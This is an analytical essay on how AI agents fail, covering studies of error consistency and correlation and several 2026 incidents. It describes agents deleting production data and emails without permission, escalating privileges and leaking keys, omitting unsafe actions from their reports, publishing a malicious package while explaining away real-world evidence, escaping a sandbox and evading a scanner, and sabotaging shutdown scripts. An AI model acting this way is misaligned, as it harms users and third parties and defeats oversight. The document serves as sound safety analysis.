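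*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but questions its meaning. A model may lose track of something it read early in a long run, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post predicts that losing track causes most of the inconsistency, and proposes testing this by restoring the forgotten information just before the failure to see whether the model corrects itself. If the prediction is right, many of the errors are lapses. They would look random because each run loses something different, but would share a cause that affects every long run.

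### Size and newer models

The claim about model size has held up least well. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original data and found that error-incoherence rises almost automatically as models become more accurate. They showed that for multiple-choice questions, it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125.

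Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first wrong every time, always in the same way, and the second wrong three times. Three answers differ from its usual ones and 13 are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 3/13, or 23%. A larger model gets each question wrong once in ten tries. Two answers differ from its usual ones and two are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 100%, even though it changes its answer less often than the small model.

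Graham and colleagues tried four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the same happened on GPQA. The larger models were therefore more consistent by these measures, although the same data had seemed to show the reverse. The data still support the narrower finding that the errors larger models still make on hard questions are less likely to be the same every time.

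This reanalysis casts less doubt on the finding about reasoning length. Long and short attempts at the same question had similar accuracy, so accuracy cannot explain much of the difference between them. Models are also less accurate on questions that take more reasoning, which should lower the measure, but it rose.

The original experiments used models from the summer of 2025, now several generations old. Graham and colleagues also tested 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 questions with clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, 20 times each. Another AI model grouped the answers into mutually contradictory positions. On average, the models took about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency. Individual models took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

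These results are not a replication, because the questions were chosen so that nothing in them would excuse contradictory answers, and the models had no tools or long tasks. They do show that some of the inconsistency in earlier tests may have come from the questions. In an example that Hägele and colleagues selected for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected almost every time they asked. A model may switch because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished their work. Most of this resistance disappeared when researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

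Researchers had deliberately trained the least consistent models on a narrow set of bad examples. One version of GPT-4.1, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself in 20 attempts. This somewhat supports the view that an unintended goal would vary between instances. But Graham and colleagues think such models are simply broken. If so, they are poor guides to how a working agent would break a rule.

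### Errors that lead to more errors

The argument depends on slips being independent, but they can be linked even within a single run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews studies of coding, tool use and reasoning in which agents were more likely to make an error after they had already made one. The first error also tended to come many steps before its effects were visible. For example, an agent that saves the wrong file name at step 10 may use it for the next 40 steps without noticing the mistake.

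Restarting an agent does not always limit the damage either. The same work reports that agents restored after an interruption can repeat actions they had completed, including payments. In tests of recovery, half or more of simple retries produced duplicate effects. A repeated payment charges the customer twice, even though the agent had no rule to get around and no reason to persist.

### Errors that different models share

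In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They left out all other questions so that agreement on correct answers could not inflate the result. Their data covered the responses of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another.

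| | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| **349 models** | 42% | 13% |
| **71 models** | 60% | 33% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about seven percentage points in the larger set and two in the smaller, so buying models from different companies gives little protection against shared errors. When one of the models graded the others, it scored weaker ones too generously because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

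The study also simulated a job market in which no model broke any rules. Twenty firms each used an AI model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked one of 20 real models at random, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poorly suited to the job, but an applicant whom the models underrated had little chance of finding a firm that ranked them higher.

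Later work, including the tests on Colombian law and on forecasting, has mostly confirmed that models share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measures both the random and the shared part of the error. The random deviations of one model's repeated estimates were nearly uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03), while the average errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65 after adjustment for a few extreme questions. Wrong entries in the answer key could make models appear to share errors, but removing the 5.5% of questions that looked suspect changed the average error on each question by only about 5%.

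Random deviations resemble slips and appear to be as independent as the argument assumes. Shared errors resemble mistakes, and they occur across different models as well as across copies of the same one.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a committee of models can be. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available models acting as judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. They showed mathematically that when members share errors, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below a certain level, however many members join. Their model also predicted the committees' actual losses better when it allowed for shared errors than when it assumed independent ones.

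Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tests something closer to the work that agents do. It repeats a 1980s experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers separately wrote the same program, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In the new version, coding agents built on 23 AI models wrote the program in three programming languages. The programs' failures were concentrated in a few kinds of bug, which reappeared in programs that looked quite different. Groups of three programs that voted on the answer were still more reliable, on average, than a single program.

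## Deleted databases and inboxes: ordinary errors with severe results

Even a random error can do serious harm if it happens in the wrong place. A deleted database is gone whether or not the agent would delete it again, which weakens the argument that slips limit themselves because an agent has no reason to repeat them. In three incidents in 2026, agents deleted data that its owners wanted to keep, and the severity depended mostly on what the agent could reach and whether anyone could undo the damage.

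### PocketOS: a borrowed token and a wrong guess

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, a coding agent deleted the live database that the company's customers depend on, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In the most direct account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent took one from a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created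 the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the production data in nine seconds.

Some retellings get the credential wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but the command in Crane's post went to Railway with a Railway token. Railway later published the same command.

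Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they seemed to have been deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, but it eventually recovered everything. In a post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps off-site backups for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

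The incident combines a violation with a mistake. Nobody had given the agent the token for this purpose or asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. As the agent quoted it, the rule covers only commands for git, a tool that tracks versions of code, but the agent could have recognised that deleting a whole volume was at least as serious. But it did not set out to destroy live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If the guess had been right, the same violation would have destroyed only test data. The incident is close to one of Reason's misventions.

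The agent's explanation is weaker evidence than the confession Crane takes it for. When asked about its past actions, a language model writes new text based on whatever record is in its context, so it may give a plausible reconstruction rather than the real cause. The command and the source of the token are firmer evidence.

### Opus 5: the wrong address

On 28 July 2026, a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to repair the structure of a database for a personal project. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the developer had given the agent access to the production database. The agent ran a command in Prisma, a tool for changing the structure of databases, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma may need a disposable "shadow database" for this comparison. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

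*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article on Prisma's blog, explains how a single wrong address can erase a production database. Prisma uses a shadow database to replay every earlier change from the beginning, so it empties that database at the start of each run. It does not ask for confirmation, because a shadow database should never contain anything of value. Prisma usually creates the shadow database automatically, but many hosting services don't allow this, so the user has to supply an address by hand.

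The developer lost the tables about ten minutes into the session. The agent reported the loss itself, and a Russian news report quotes its message ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") in the headline, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Backups saved only part of the data, though the developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of it.

Nothing in these accounts suggests a violation. The developer had granted the access, and losing the tables did nothing to help the repair. The error was a slip if the agent meant to enter a different address, and a mistake if it thought the address belonged to a test copy or did not know that Prisma would empty the database. Only a record of the agent's steps could show which it was.

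The error was partly predictable, though. Prisma's documentation already told users not to enter the same address for both databases, because doing so might delete all their data. Prisma's developers knew where people were likely to go wrong, much as the British railways could have known which signals drivers were likely to pass at red. The newest version of Prisma has no shadow database, so neither users nor agents can make this error in it.

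### Summer Yue's inbox: a lost instruction

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people want. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old messages in some of her other email accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

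Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about what happened next and included a description of her screenshots. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times not to continue. It kept running commands, including one labelled "Nuclear option", which moved everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a keep list. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut it down. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

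Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent's software replaces older text with a shorter summary when the language model runs out of space. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, including both its instructions and everything it reads. Yue had tested the same procedure for weeks on a small inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary apparently left out her instruction to wait.

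If so, the incident began with a lapse that, like those of Alexander's pilots, was not self-limiting. A lost instruction can affect every action that follows, unlike a mistyped file name, which spoils only one. With the restriction gone, the agent was competently doing its remaining job of clearing out an inbox.

The deletions after 6:00 p.m. are harder to classify. If the model received Yue's messages and kept deleting, those deletions were violations, because she had just restated the limit. But the software may have held her messages until the agent finished what it was doing. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but Yue's messages all contained other words.

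The agent's own account also complicates the lapse explanation. When Yue questioned it afterwards, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But her question may have put the instruction back into its context. Yue was unsure of the cause. In replies quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said that she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but might have missed one. A better test than asking the agent would be to restart it from just before the first deletion, with her instruction restored, and see whether it waited.

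### What decided the severity

| | Speed | Lost | Recovered | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PocketOS** | 9 seconds | The production database and, apparently, its backups | Everything, after more than 30 hours | A violation resting on a mistake |
| **Opus 5** | One command, about 10 minutes into the session | 22 tables | Most of it, partly by rebuilding | A slip or a mistake |
| **Yue's inbox** | At least 3 minutes | Hundreds of emails | Probably recoverable from the trash | A lapse, possibly followed by violations |

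An agent's permissions limit how much damage an error can do. Crane complained that every Railway token had full access to the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the option obvious. Either way, with a token that could only manage domains, the PocketOS deletion would have failed with an error. Similarly, if the Opus 5 agent had been limited to reading the production database, Prisma could not have emptied it, even with the wrong address.

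Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. That speed left people no time to intervene. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the agent's handling of junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A deletion that follows such a link can remove files far from where the agent is working. Of these cases, this is one of the closest to a pure accident.

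The agents that deleted the 22 tables and the 48,000 files both admitted what they had done. An agent can notice its own slip, as pilots do, but when a command finishes in seconds, it may be too late to undo the damage.

Whether an action can be undone therefore matters more than how quickly somebody notices it. Railway gave customers 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made on its website, but the command that the PocketOS agent used took effect immediately. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same command and asked on Railway's support forum whether any backup survived. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the command. Yue's agent, by contrast, moved messages to the trash. Clean Email's *How To Recover Deleted Emails*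 says that Gmail users can restore messages from the trash for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered hers.

Backups help only if they survive the accident and can be restored. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season of television. The backups failed, and months of work were permanently lost.

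Estimates of expected harm have to allow for cases like these. In the invented example, the newer agent's slips caused 200 units of expected harm and its violations 3,170. But if one slip in 1,000 did 15,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one, slips would cause about as much expected harm as violations. That multiple is large but not absurd. If an ordinary slip wastes a minute of somebody's time, 15,000 minutes is about six working weeks, and a small company could easily spend that long repairing the loss of a database. An average severity taken from everyday slips can therefore be far too low. This doesn't show that slips are worse than violations, which may have rare, very harmful cases of their own.

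### The Agent Meltdowns experiments

News reports tend to cover the worst cases and leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often an ordinary error leads to harm. In a controlled test for *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or analysing data on a web page, and made each job run into an ordinary error. They define an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows a harmless error when nobody is trying to trick the agent.

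The agents worked inside a container, an isolated software environment where the researchers could intercept requests and send back false errors. They used seven errors:

- a local file was missing
- a script needed another piece of software that did not exist
- the agent lacked permission to read a file
- a protected file could be opened only with administrator rights
- a web page returned a "not found" error
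- a web page arrived without the details the user wanted
- a website refused access because of too many requests

The agents could still reach the rest of the internet. The researchers also ran the same jobs without the errors, for comparison.

Jha and colleagues tested four programs that let a model act as an agent: OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and the HAL Generalist Agent. They mostly used GPT-5, but also tried five other OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, as well as Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. A smaller trial used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8.

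Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, and the affected runs had two on average. The 406 successful runs without an error included only one such behaviour. A language model rated the runs. Its labels for types of behaviour matched those of human experts 96.5% of the time, but a second model agreed with it only 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown.

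Agents running GPT-5 tried to gain or use administrator rights 44 times in 72 runs with the protected file. When a web page was missing, many searched the site for hidden pages, went through its owner's other accounts, or prepared emails asking the owner for the data. In one run, an agent that could not read a file learned from a log that it had administrator rights and used them to print every secret value in its environment, including the researchers' OpenAI key.

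Across all models, agents told users in their final reports about only half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours, and did not mention 41% of those that succeeded. These omissions make repair harder, because a user who receives a correct answer has no reason to check how the agent got it.

In one trial run, a GPT-5.2 agent looked for a missing text file on a researcher's website, then collected every text file from that researcher's public code. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. After the agent read it, OpenAI flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

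Jha and colleagues' explanation is that developers have trained agents to be helpful and finish tasks without teaching them enough about how to recover from errors. Runs with errors took two to three times as many steps as runs without, and those with meltdowns were longer than those without. The researchers suggest that agents looking for another way to finish come across things they should leave alone. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how the models were trained, and longer runs also give an agent more chances to do something unsafe. Stopping runs that went on too long prevented some meltdowns but greatly reduced the amount of work completed.

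Every run behind the 65% figure contained an error, so it is not a rate for everyday work. It also depends on which errors the researchers chose. The missing web page accounted for 480 of GPT-5's 912 runs with an error and caused a lot of unsafe behaviour. GPT-5 agents produced only six medium- or high-severity behaviours in 72 runs with missing software, and only four with incomplete web pages. Most of the unsafe behaviour came from errors that kept the agent from something the user had asked for.

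Not every meltdown is a violation. Some are false statements in the final report, which may be mistakes. Many people would want a helpful assistant to look for an archived copy of a missing page. Even whether using administrator rights was a violation is debatable, because the user had asked for the file's contents and, in at least one test, the system granted those rights without a password. But emailing a stranger for access to data, or switching off the checks that keep a connection secure, goes further than most users would expect.

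### Can an error set off a violation?

Because the researchers ran the same jobs with and without errors, the comparison is good evidence that the errors caused most of the unsafe behaviour. But the errors came from the environment, not from the agents. An agent that mistypes a file name will see the same "file not found" message as an agent whose file is missing. Unless it notices the mistake and corrects the name, it is in the same position as the agents in the experiment, many of which started searching in places they had no reason to look. A slip can therefore probably lead to a violation, although the experiments did not test this directly.

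PocketOS fits the pattern. The agent met an ordinary obstacle, a credential mismatch, and responded by taking a token and deleting a volume. Madden describes a similar sequence in database tools. When older commands stopped because they would destroy data, the error message named the option that would force them through, and agents used it. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. Madden, who was promoting a version of Prisma without these commands, blames the tools rather than the agents. Still, forcing a command past a warning about data loss is close to a violation, even if the agent believes the data is only a test copy.

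The person using the agent can make this more likely. In the Opus 4.8 trial, half the runs used a mode in which Claude Code keeps working until it reaches a goal the user has set. With this mode, medium- and high-severity behaviours rose from 39 to 52, and successful ones from 26 to 35. In one of these runs, the agent found that the network was blocking its request, and it rightly stopped and wrote down what it had learned. The software around the model then prompted it to continue. The agent got round the block and saved instructions for doing so in a memory that later agents would read. The dataset it was trying to get had never existed.

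The categories still work for single actions, but it is no longer safe to estimate the expected harm from slips and violations separately, because a slip may set off a violation. If one in 100 of the newer agent's 2,000 slips did so, the 20 extra violations would add about 1,270 units of expected harm, more than six times what the slips do directly. Reducing slips would then also reduce violations, which strengthens the case for ordinary reliability work.

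### When slips limit themselves

The claim is most convincing for actions that fail visibly. If an agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the attempt fails, nothing changes, and the agent can correct the name. The claim is also convincing when somebody can reverse the action in time, as with a message in the trash. The agent also has to keep the information it needs to recognise the error. Yue's agent could not notice that it was breaking an instruction that had dropped out of its working text.

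A slip can do all its damage in one successful command. The wrong address produced no error message, because Prisma treated the database as a shadow database and emptied all 22 tables, as it was designed to. The agent had no reason to repeat the error, but the data was already gone. Slips may be "self-limiting" in how often they recur, but the first one can still be severe.

People who build and configure the tools control most of these conditions. They can issue narrower permissions, delay deletions and keep backups where the agent cannot reach them. These measures are especially dependable against slips, because an agent that types the wrong address is not looking for a way around them. They are less certain to work against violations. A 48-hour delay protects data only if it applies to every method of deletion, and the PocketOS agent used the one method that had no delay, apparently without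 trying to avoid it.

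## Claude Mythos 5's malicious package: persistence after obstacles

The agents that deleted databases did their damage in a single command, so those incidents are poor evidence of how an agent responds to obstacles. A 2026 run of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, is better evidence. The model took 1,881 actions and spent most of them trying to put malicious software on PyPI, the public repository where most Python programmers get packages of code. Anthropic first described the run in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), then analyzed it more thoroughly in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic was investigating its own model, but it released the run's transcript so that others could check the work.

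### The run

Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. Anthropic runs such exercises on new models without the filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking, to learn what the models can do. An outside company, Irregular, had built this one around a fictional firm. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the practice machines did have internet access, so the model could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

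| Actions | What the model did |
|---|---|
| **30** | Reached the real internet |
| **60–69** | Decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI |
| **81–82** | Wrote that PyPI looked real, then decided that it was simulated |
| **85–300** | Tried many email providers, because it needed an address to register with PyPI |
| **300–560** | Looked for a phone number to register with, and briefly for money to pay for one |
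| **1,395–1,450** | Published the package, which real machines installed |
| **1,456–1,560** | Collected login details and used them on a real company's systems |
| **1,685–1,881** | Worked on a second package until the session timed out |

A document in the exercise indicated that someone at the fictional firm regularly installed a package that did not exist on PyPI, so the model planned to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the firm's simulated machine to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the designers intended this solution but thinks it plausible.

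The model took about 1,330 actions, or 70% of the run, between the decision and the first publication. In that time email providers turned it away, it found no usable phone number, and several attempts to get money failed. It kept looking, eventually got around the obstacles and published three versions of the package. In this run the model behaved like the agent assumed in the retry calculation, which stays just as willing to try again after each failure.

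Most of these obstacles, though, were ordinary hurdles to opening an account, which a harmless agent would also have met, rather than prohibitions on attacking anyone. Nobody had given the model a list of permitted systems either. It could recognise for itself that an exercise does not permit an attack on strangers, and it crossed that limit. The run is therefore very good evidence of persistence, but weaker evidence that the model would get round a clearly stated limit.

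PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in closed environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details to the model, which used them to get into the company's live database. The damage depended largely on who installed the package first, and would probably have been much greater if ordinary programmers had. The model did nothing to limit the damage, since it mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

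### Explaining away the evidence

The model considered whether PyPI was real. At action 81 it wrote that the site's protection against automated registration "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and because the date was in 2026. A language model's training data ends before anyone uses it, so the current date can look to the model like an invented future one.

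To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system, the researchers showed the results of its actions to separate instances of the model, one at a time and without context. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model clearly labelled about 1% of the evidence as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

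Bias may not explain all of this gap. The model had read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to give less weight to signs to the contrary. The separate instances had not read that statement, and they had to answer a question that the model could pass over during the run.

But the model's doubts also faded while evidence against its belief was building up. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, only about 15% did. After the first compaction, around action 870, the share fell to almost zero and stayed there while the package went online. It jumped to about 40% after a second compaction, around action 1,690. The model's stated beliefs may therefore have depended partly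 on what each compaction kept.

The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described its reply as a private note that the people running the exercise would not read. It did so 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. Once, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, it replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the figure was really 1% to 2%, although it had learned nothing new about the target.

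### What changed the model's actions

A model's answers to questions don't show what affected its behaviour, so the researchers used resampling. They restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the recorded run, often with one detail changed, and watched what it did next.

In one experiment, the researchers restarted the model at action 58, when it was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the package. They edited the preceding results to make the internet look more real or more obviously fake, then let the model continue for five turns, each made up of a piece of reasoning and the action that followed it. At action 67, evidence of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whether the researchers had added real-looking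 evidence, fake-looking evidence or none. At action 58 it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, again with no clear effect from the edits. In one replay the model wrote that this was either the real PyPI index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The decision was not inevitable. The model took the step within five turns in 45% of the replays from action 67, and it might have done so later in some of the others.

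A plain statement had much more effect than hints. When the researchers added one line to a result saying that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never tried to publish the package by its original route. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. This is not the kind of persistence that matters for violations, because the model had stopped targeting the real host and was looking for a fake one. A model this ready to call things simulated is still risky, since it may mistake the next real site for a simulation.

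The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope and that it must not touch any others. They placed the reminder at different distances from the point where the replay began.

| Turns between the reminder and the replay | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| **0** | 90% |
| **1** | 55% |
| **2** | 45% |
| **3** | 40% |
| **No reminder** | 0% |

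Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. Summer Yue's instruction had apparently dropped out of the agent's context, whereas this reminder was still in the model's context, three turns back. The turns in between apparently came from the original recording, so the model was reading a transcript in which it had already carried on after the reminder. It may have taken this as a sign that carrying on was acceptable.

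The effect of the reminder falls steeply at first and then levels off, so these four figures are not enough to predict how much effect a rule given at the start of a run would have 1,881 actions later. They do suggest that a company should not rely on such a rule. The percentages should also be read with some caution because an AI model sorted the replays, and because the model being tested could see a record of its earlier misbehaviour when it restarted. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single figure.

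None of these edits blocked an action outright. To see what happens after a block, Anthropic tested the run against auto mode, a feature of its coding product that checks each proposed action and blocks dangerous ones, giving a reason. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a small number of replays from those points, the model often tried a similar action to get around the block, and auto mode blocked that too. These replays are the closest the experiments come to directly testing whether violations persist after a block.

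The variations were simple, and Anthropic expects that auto mode would have stopped the attack, though it did not run enough replays to estimate how often the model would get through. Auto mode also asks the user what to do after three refusals in a row. This is much like stopping the run and alerting a person when a violation is blocked, which greatly reduced expected harm in the invented example.

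### A model that stopped by itself

Anthropic's July account included a more hopeful case. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, was working on another of Irregular's exercises when its target machine reached a 24-hour limit and shut down. The model went looking for the target and reached the open internet. It wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) while testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, mistook the machines it found for other competitors' targets and broke into one company's system. At action 1,238 it recognised that the company was real, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic was encouraged that its most recent model had stopped without prompting.

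When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. The rate fell to zero when they substituted a fictitious company, so evidence that the company was real did matter. The rate rose to 100% when they inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the situation was real.

How long the model would have continued depends on how its decisions are related. If it has a 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, independently of the other blocks, the chance that it is still going after n blocks is 0.945ⁿ. That is about 50% after 12 blocks (120 actions) and about 10% after 40 blocks (400 actions). On this assumption the model would most likely stop at some point, but nobody could predict when.

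If the decisions about whether to stop in each block are correlated, a run may never stop. Suppose half of all runs have an 11% chance of stopping in each block and the other half never stop. The chance of stopping in the first block is still 5.5% on average, but about 50% of runs are still going after 40 blocks. In the most extreme case, 5.5% of runs stop in the first block and the other 94.5% never stop.

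Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. The momentum effect suggests correlation, since a few more turns of the same activity made the model less likely to obey a reminder.

Correlation matters more within a single run than between instances, because a decision to stop also prevents everything that would have followed. Over 40 blocks, the model would continue for about 15 on average if its decisions were independent and about 38 if they were completely correlated. If each block does the same damage, the correlated case causes about two and a half times as much harm, even though a test of ten actions could not distinguish the two cases.

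### Offering a way out

The same research model often gave up when it had a legitimate way to do so. The researchers changed its instructions to say that if a fault in the environment made the task impossible, it could end the task with a command and a valid reason, without penalty. The model then gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered that its target had gone. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of the replays that started when it was deliberating about whether the internet was real. So the intrusion depended heavily on the lack of any other way to finish. Correcting an impossible check also gives the model a legitimate way to finish.

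A fault in Anthropic's own software shows what can happen when an agent cannot end its task. In January 2026, during another of these exercises, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times over the rest of the run. After failing to reach the target by permitted means, it found a way onto the internet, broke into another organisation's machine, and read one person's private information. Jha and colleagues' experiments suggested that an agent's own error could lead to a violation, and that happened here outside an experiment. The agent was probably not trying to get the flag by any means, since it tried to quit eight times.

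Companies can also train models to accept failure, but Anthropic left some of this training out of Mythos 5. It had built a few training tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released that version and now considers the choice a mistake. In later simulated tests, a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

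This partly supports the objection that systematic failures are easier to fix, because one change in training improved the model's behaviour generally. But the history of Mythos 5 also suggests that companies may be slow to make the change, because persistence is useful in ordinary work and training it away may remove something customers value.

### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier, similar problem in a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's staff were using the model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, under monitoring. The company paused this internal use after the model repeatedly got around restrictions. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying.

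In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest instructions asked entrants to post publicly on GitHub. The sandbox, which was meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside it, blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The harm was slight, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure.

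In another case, the model noticed that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way around it. It said both to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

This second case resembles the hypothetical agent that disables a check after losing permission to delete it. Unlike Mythos 5, OpenAI's model could not plausibly have thought the barrier was fake. It also persisted while being open about what it was doing.

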